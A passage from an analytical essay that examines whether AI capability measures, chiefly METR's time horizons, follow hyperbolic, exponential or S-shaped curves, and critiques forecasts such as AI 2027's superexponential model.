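| 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 512 | 360 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 32,768 | 262,144 |
| 8 | 262,144 | infinite |

For six years, the columns differ by at most 43%. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower end, so we could not distinguish the two histories with measurements of this quality. Two years later, one forecast is infinite, while the other is about two years of full-time work. Joined phases in economic history can look like a hyperbola in the same way.

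The data are therefore compatible with a hyperbola, but the circumstances fit a single change better. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. It appeared in programming and mathematics, where companies had been able to use much more reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. It did not appear on WeirdML, which has unusual restrictions that this training had not targeted. The WeirdML evidence is weak, however, because there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that "reasoning" stands for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer.

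A feedback loop is an unlikely cause of the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development as late as February 2026. AI systems were helping researchers before then, but hardly enough to double the pace of progress in 2024. If such a loop has become important since, it should appear in results from late 2026 onwards, and we can't predict its strength from a curve fitted to earlier data.

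Sudden changes may also continue. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well models do without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes in 2026. A smooth curve through this jump would turn sharply upwards, but one model scoring near the limit of the test is not enough to establish a new trend.

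A series of changes of pace could still lead to a singularity if the gaps between them shrank fast enough, as with Hanson's growth phases. But the time horizon has had only one clear change of pace since 2019.

### A hyperbola that won by mistake

In 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, a forum post claimed that METR's time horizons fitted a hyperbola much better than an exponential. The total squared error was 0.21 for a hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential.

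A reader checked the code and found that the author had fitted the two curves differently. The hyperbola was fitted by minimising the squared errors in the horizons themselves, and the exponential by minimising the squared errors in their logarithms. The first method gives much more weight to long horizons. If a curve is 10% too high for a model with a horizon of 1 minute and for another with a horizon of 100 minutes, the raw errors are 0.1 minutes and 10 minutes. After squaring, the error for the longer horizon counts 10,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are equal.

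Either method is legitimate, but the author compared the curves by their raw errors, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimize. When the reader also fitted the exponential to the raw values, its error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms, by a wider margin. The author agreed and corrected the post.

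The original results already pointed to growth very close to exponential, because the fit kept improving as q increased, up to q = 40. On a hyperbola, q is 1/(r − 1), where r is the returns parameter, so r is 1 + 1/q and dH/dt is proportional to H^(1+1/q). A larger q therefore means weaker feedback, although the reader's correction had this reversed. The value of r is 2 when q = 1, as in the population forecast, 1.5 when q = 2, and only 1.025 when q = 40, where growth is almost exponential.

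The author had set aside q = 40 as implausible and listed dates for smaller values: November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2, 15 November 2026 for q = 3, May 2027 for q = 4 and December 2027 for q = 5. The date for q = 3 is two days after von Foerster's. The first three dates have passed, and the time horizon is still finite. As with the population data, the date depends heavily on the exponent, and each increase of one in q postpones it by about six months.

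### Is the curve already bending?

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* argues for the opposite pattern in METR's data. It fits an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off, and places the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in the past. It also proposes a model in which basic abilities and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, and concludes from this model that an inflection is near. Its stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

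Epoch AI divides progress in almost the same way as the position paper, into models with and without reasoning, and finds acceleration. Their forecasts differ because Epoch AI extends each part as a straight line, whereas the position paper assumes growth will level off.

METR rejects S-curves because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The formula for a standard S-curve explains the difficulty. If H is the horizon and L its eventual ceiling, the percentage growth rate is

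k(1 − H/L)

When H is a tenth of L, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, so a doubling time of four months has risen to about four and a half. METR's data are too noisy to detect this slowdown, so small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

A claim that the inflection point has already passed is much easier to test. On a standard S-curve, the inflection comes at half the ceiling, so the horizon can at most double afterwards. If the inflection had passed by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of five hours, the ceiling would be no higher than ten hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate was too wide to settle the matter alone, but Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since gone well beyond ten hours.

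*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Wharton team's S-curve forecast from early 2026, which failed when the next model came out. The essay compares this with repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off, when in fact they kept growing. It accepts that all growth eventually ends. For example, the aircraft speed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each reaching its limits before a better one replaced it, and then stopped rising.

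For trends that nobody understands well, the essay recommends assuming that they will last about as long again as they have lasted so far. Counting from 2019, this rule predicts another seven years of rapid AI progress, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The result depends on the starting date. The faster trend that Epoch AI found began only in 2024, so the same rule predicts about two more years of it, with a 50% chance that progress either slows down or accelerates further within that time.

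### Counting solved problems

Time horizons are hard to measure once the tests become too easy for the models. Another approach is to count achievements that people already agreed were important. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) examined the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

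This count is better evidence than a milestone series, because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them instead of choosing events by hand. The rise is also far too large for careful bookkeeping to explain. But the count can't follow a hyperbola for long, because the list is fixed at 100 problems. If the pace doubled in the next six months, mathematicians and AI systems would resolve 64 more problems, leaving only four.

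The count would fall even if AI kept resolving the same share of the remaining problems. At 32% every six months, the numbers would be 32, then 22, 15 and 10. These totals alone would look like a slowdown, although the chance of any given problem being solved had not changed. Dividing the number of solutions by the number of problems still open corrects for this, but it doesn't correct for difficulty, since the remaining problems are probably harder than those solved first.

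A burst of solutions can also come from steady progress. If many of the problems are about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could make a large group of them solvable at once, after which the number of new solutions would drop. A longer list would delay that drop but would have to include less prominent problems, which may be easier. The jump from at most four solutions a year to 32 in six months shows that AI has become much better at mathematics. One jump isn't enough to show whether the pace is still increasing, so it can't be used to predict the date of a singularity.

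## Can a measure of AI capability reach infinity without anything infinite happening?

If an AI system's time horizon became infinite on some date, it might mean only that the system had stopped making a certain kind of mistake. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains this with mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works on average before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes per 1,000 hours of work, and engineers reduce that number by one every year.

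| Year | Mistakes per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | One-hour tasks without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 hours | 99.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 200 hours | 99.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 500 hours | 99.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures is 1,000/(10 − t) hours, the same r = 2 hyperbola as in the population forecast. It becomes infinite in year 10, while reliability merely reaches 100%.

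In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that became infinite at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his coordinates. They call it a coordinate singularity because, unlike the infinity at the hole's centre, it disappears when we measure the same facts in another way.

### Which changes of measure matter

Most changes of measure alter the shape of a growth curve without removing a singularity. For example, chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning, ignoring draws. The table shows a program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves.

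| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its probability of winning levels off. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, so the first two measures contain the same information. Ord points out that someone writing a headline about chess programs improving "only linearly" could just as well have written "exponentially".

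But taking logarithms can't remove a singularity. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm, although the logarithm grows much more slowly. In the milestone model of Bellina and colleagues, for example, the number of milestones is the logarithm of their pace, apart from constants, and both become infinite on the same date.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one of them grows without limit, the other does too. If one has a singularity, the other has one at the same time. But one can grow super-exponentially while the other does not. For example, e^(e^t) grows super-exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

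A new measure can remove a singularity only if it maps all values up to infinity onto a finite range, as converting odds to percentages does. The reverse conversion can create one. If a test score rises from 50% by five percentage points a year, it reaches 100% in year 10. The odds of a correct answer are 1 at the start, 3 in year 5, 9 in year 8, 19 in year 9 and infinite in year 10.

This gets rid of infinities a little too easily, because 1/A is always zero when A is infinite. On von Foerster's hyperbola, for example, the amount of land per person falls in a straight line and reaches zero in November 2026. Nothing in that graph is infinite, but a world with no land per person is just as impossible as one with infinitely many people. So we also have to ask whether the finite value describes something that could happen. A system could make no mistakes of a certain kind, but software can't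 be infinitely efficient, because it would have to complete tasks with no computing at all.

A measure can also become infinite because it covers too little of AI capability. Ord gives the example of a system with unlimited effective computing power, which would solve many problems but might still do badly on those whose answers nobody has a clear way to rate.

### An infinite horizon in December 2028

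The best-known forecast with an infinite time horizon is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, measured as the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

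They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. All of them together take

4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The curve through these doublings is an ordinary hyperbola of the form C/(t* − t)^q, with q about 6.6.

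| Doublings | Months after March 2025 | 80% horizon, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | about 6 weeks |
| 15 | 35.7 | about 4 years |
| 20 | 39.5 | about 130 years |
| 30 | 43.1 | about 134,000 years |
| no limit | 45 | infinite |

Lifland gave this version a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%, with most of the remainder going to a plain exponential. The dates in the table leave out a second effect in their model, in which AI speeds up AI research, which would bring the dates forward.

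Because the hyperbola approaches infinity at a finite date, its forecast for a superhuman coder depends less on the difficult judgement of what time horizon such a coder would need. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The hyperbola reaches these two levels less than eight months apart, compared with more than two years for an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

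The 10%, however, matters a great deal and rests mostly on intuition. A graph published with the scenario used 15%. Lifland later estimated from his own coding experience how much easier successive doublings should get. He got 7% per doubling by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% by comparing tasks that take weeks with tasks that take years. The project's next model used 8%. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only the percentage.

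| Each doubling is shorter by | Total time | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 64 months | July 2030 |
| 8% | 56 months | November 2029 |
| 10% | 45 months | December 2028 |
| 15% | 30 months | September 2027 |
| 30% | 15 months | June 2026 |

### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. One objection was that the date of the infinity does not depend on how capable AI is now. The sum contains only the first doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks, so a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would also become infinite after 45 months.

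AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that the doubling time should depend on the horizon a system has reached, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. This reply works. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each one is 10% shorter than the last and the doubling after them takes 4.5 months, the first must take about 16 years, and the horizon reaches infinity 163 years after the start.

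A harder objection to answer is that curves with very different forecasts can fit the same data. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months by then. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit, and said it relied more on theoretical arguments for the hyperbola than on the data.

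Its main argument about skills is that long tasks depend heavily on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does, so improving them should lengthen the horizon more and more. This is a reason to expect doublings to get easier at some point, but it doesn't imply that they get easier by a constant percentage, which is the kind of rule needed to calculate a date when the horizon becomes infinite.

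Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched the past poorly. Much of the mismatch came from a programming error in the part where AI speeds up research. The model started with AI making research 1.1 times as fast and ended with 8.5 times. Halfway between, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. When run backwards, the faulty formula gave values below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. Correcting the error made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. This correction, changes prompted by another critic and a few of the project's own changes together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

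### How the forecast has done

At the end of 2025, the best models had 80% horizons of about half an hour. The 10% rule gives 65 minutes for that date, even without any speed-up from AI research, and the graph published with *AI 2027* showed about four hours. The forecast therefore overestimated progress in its first nine months.

Horizons at a 50% success rate have since caught up with the rule. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in March 2025, the rule gives 5.3 hours for February 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives 40 hours for November 2026, and leading models now have horizons of about a working week.

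An exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest reported figure, also goes from 50 minutes to about 40 hours in that time, so this close match is not evidence of a coming infinity. By December 2027 the hyperbola reaches two and a half working years and the exponential about three months, but METR would need much longer tasks to tell which was right.

### From horizons to coding speed

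The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the original forecast in December 2025. In the new model, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, rather than less time. Effective compute combines the computing used for training with the efficiency of the software. The horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute, and the date depends on how quickly companies reach that level.

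With typical settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one. The largest part of the delay, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help in the meantime. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo also tried a plain exponential, which moved full automation of coding to 2034, five years later than with the hyperbola. When he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the exponential gave 2030. Changing the doubling time therefore moved the date by four years, nearly as much as replacing the hyperbola with a curve that has no singularity.

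METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for being sensitive to this choice. Changing only how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the project estimated that AI progress had run at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and no longer relied mainly on time horizons. The project had found no agreement on how fast horizons should accelerate, and it was unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

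It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

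Nothing in this calculation becomes infinite, yet the project got similar dates from uplift, time horizons and company revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent, since the same few people chose the inputs to all of them. But it shows that a forecast of rapid automation doesn't require a singularity.

### Does an infinite horizon make sense?

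The METR researchers who introduced the time horizon expected it to become infinite eventually. If an AI system can do every task that human experts can do, with at least the required success rate, no task is too long for it and its time horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so they reasoned that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential.

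Kokotajlo thinks the natural meaning of a horizon is that you should hire a person for tasks much longer than it and use the AI for tasks much shorter. By this definition, a system that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic had been less sure of this in 2025. They pointed out in a footnote that METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not whether it does better than people, and that the success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer.

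A finite system doesn't necessarily have a finite horizon. The rules for long addition, for example, fit on one page and work for numbers of any length. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog assumed otherwise, objecting that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon might grow to 1,000 or 10,000 years but would always be finite.

A better objection came up in an online discussion of the forecast. Every complex system has some chance of error, so a system that is 99% reliable on million-year tasks must be less reliable on ten-million-year tasks, even if each of these is just ten of the shorter tasks in a row. If the ten parts are independent, the system completes all of them 90% of the time. After 69 parts its success rate falls to 50%, so its 50% horizon is finite, at 69 million years.

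The result depends on the risk staying the same throughout the task. Suppose instead that a system has a 10% chance of ruining a project in the first year, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, because it finds and repairs more of its mistakes as the work goes on. Its success rate falls each year but levels off at 81%, so its 80% horizon is infinite even though its 90% horizon is one year. Both sides can therefore be right, because longer tasks can always be less reliable and the horizon can still be infinite if the extra risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

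The AI Futures Project also gives the AI time and computing in proportion to the time a person would need for the task. A system that works 100 times as fast as a person could then make 100 attempts. If each had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But the system would have to recognise which attempt had worked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that already benefit from repeated attempts on software tasks with clear tests, by retrying until the tests pass. On other tasks, agents often make poor judgements and struggle to recognise their mistakes.

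An infinite horizon would matter less for an intelligence explosion than it might seem. Ord notes that a system with one might still be worse than people at learning from few examples, learning on the job, or having original ideas, and that another system could solve much harder problems with less computing. A horizon also measures how long the tasks are, not how fast the system does them. Research takes time even when nothing goes wrong, so an infinite horizon would not by itself shorten each round of AI research.

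### Measuring AI against people

People also fail more often at longer tasks. In early 2026, a forum post proposed measuring the longest tasks at which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR had tested. This quantifies Kokotajlo's idea of a horizon.

On one-minute tasks, METR's fitted curves put the odds of success at about 13 to 1 for people and 60 to 1 for GPT-5. Each doubling in task length lowers those odds by 32% for people and 44% for GPT-5. GPT-5's odds fall to the human level at about four and a half hours, which is its human-relative horizon. Its ordinary 50% horizon is shorter, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the 50% horizon for people is 1 hour 38 minutes.

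Up to late 2025, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the ordinary horizon. If an AI system starts with better odds of success than people, the human-relative horizon becomes infinite once the system's odds fall no faster than theirs as tasks get longer. The post's author therefore thought a hyperbola was the more natural curve. The fitted curve reached infinity around September 2026, but the statistical support for a hyperbola was weak and depended on which early models the author left out.

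Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon came close to infinity earlier than forecast. The model's odds of success fall by 33% with each doubling of task length, almost exactly the human figure, which put this horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. By the ordinary measure, its horizon was about five hours. The fitted curves for the model and for people cross at 444 billion minutes, where both have a success rate of only a few in a million. The author warned against taking the larger figure literally.

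It also depends on limited evidence about how well people perform. METR has said that its testers did not have strong enough incentives to succeed, and it has tested hardly anyone on the longest tasks. According to the fitted curve, people have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would complete half of such tasks, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes.
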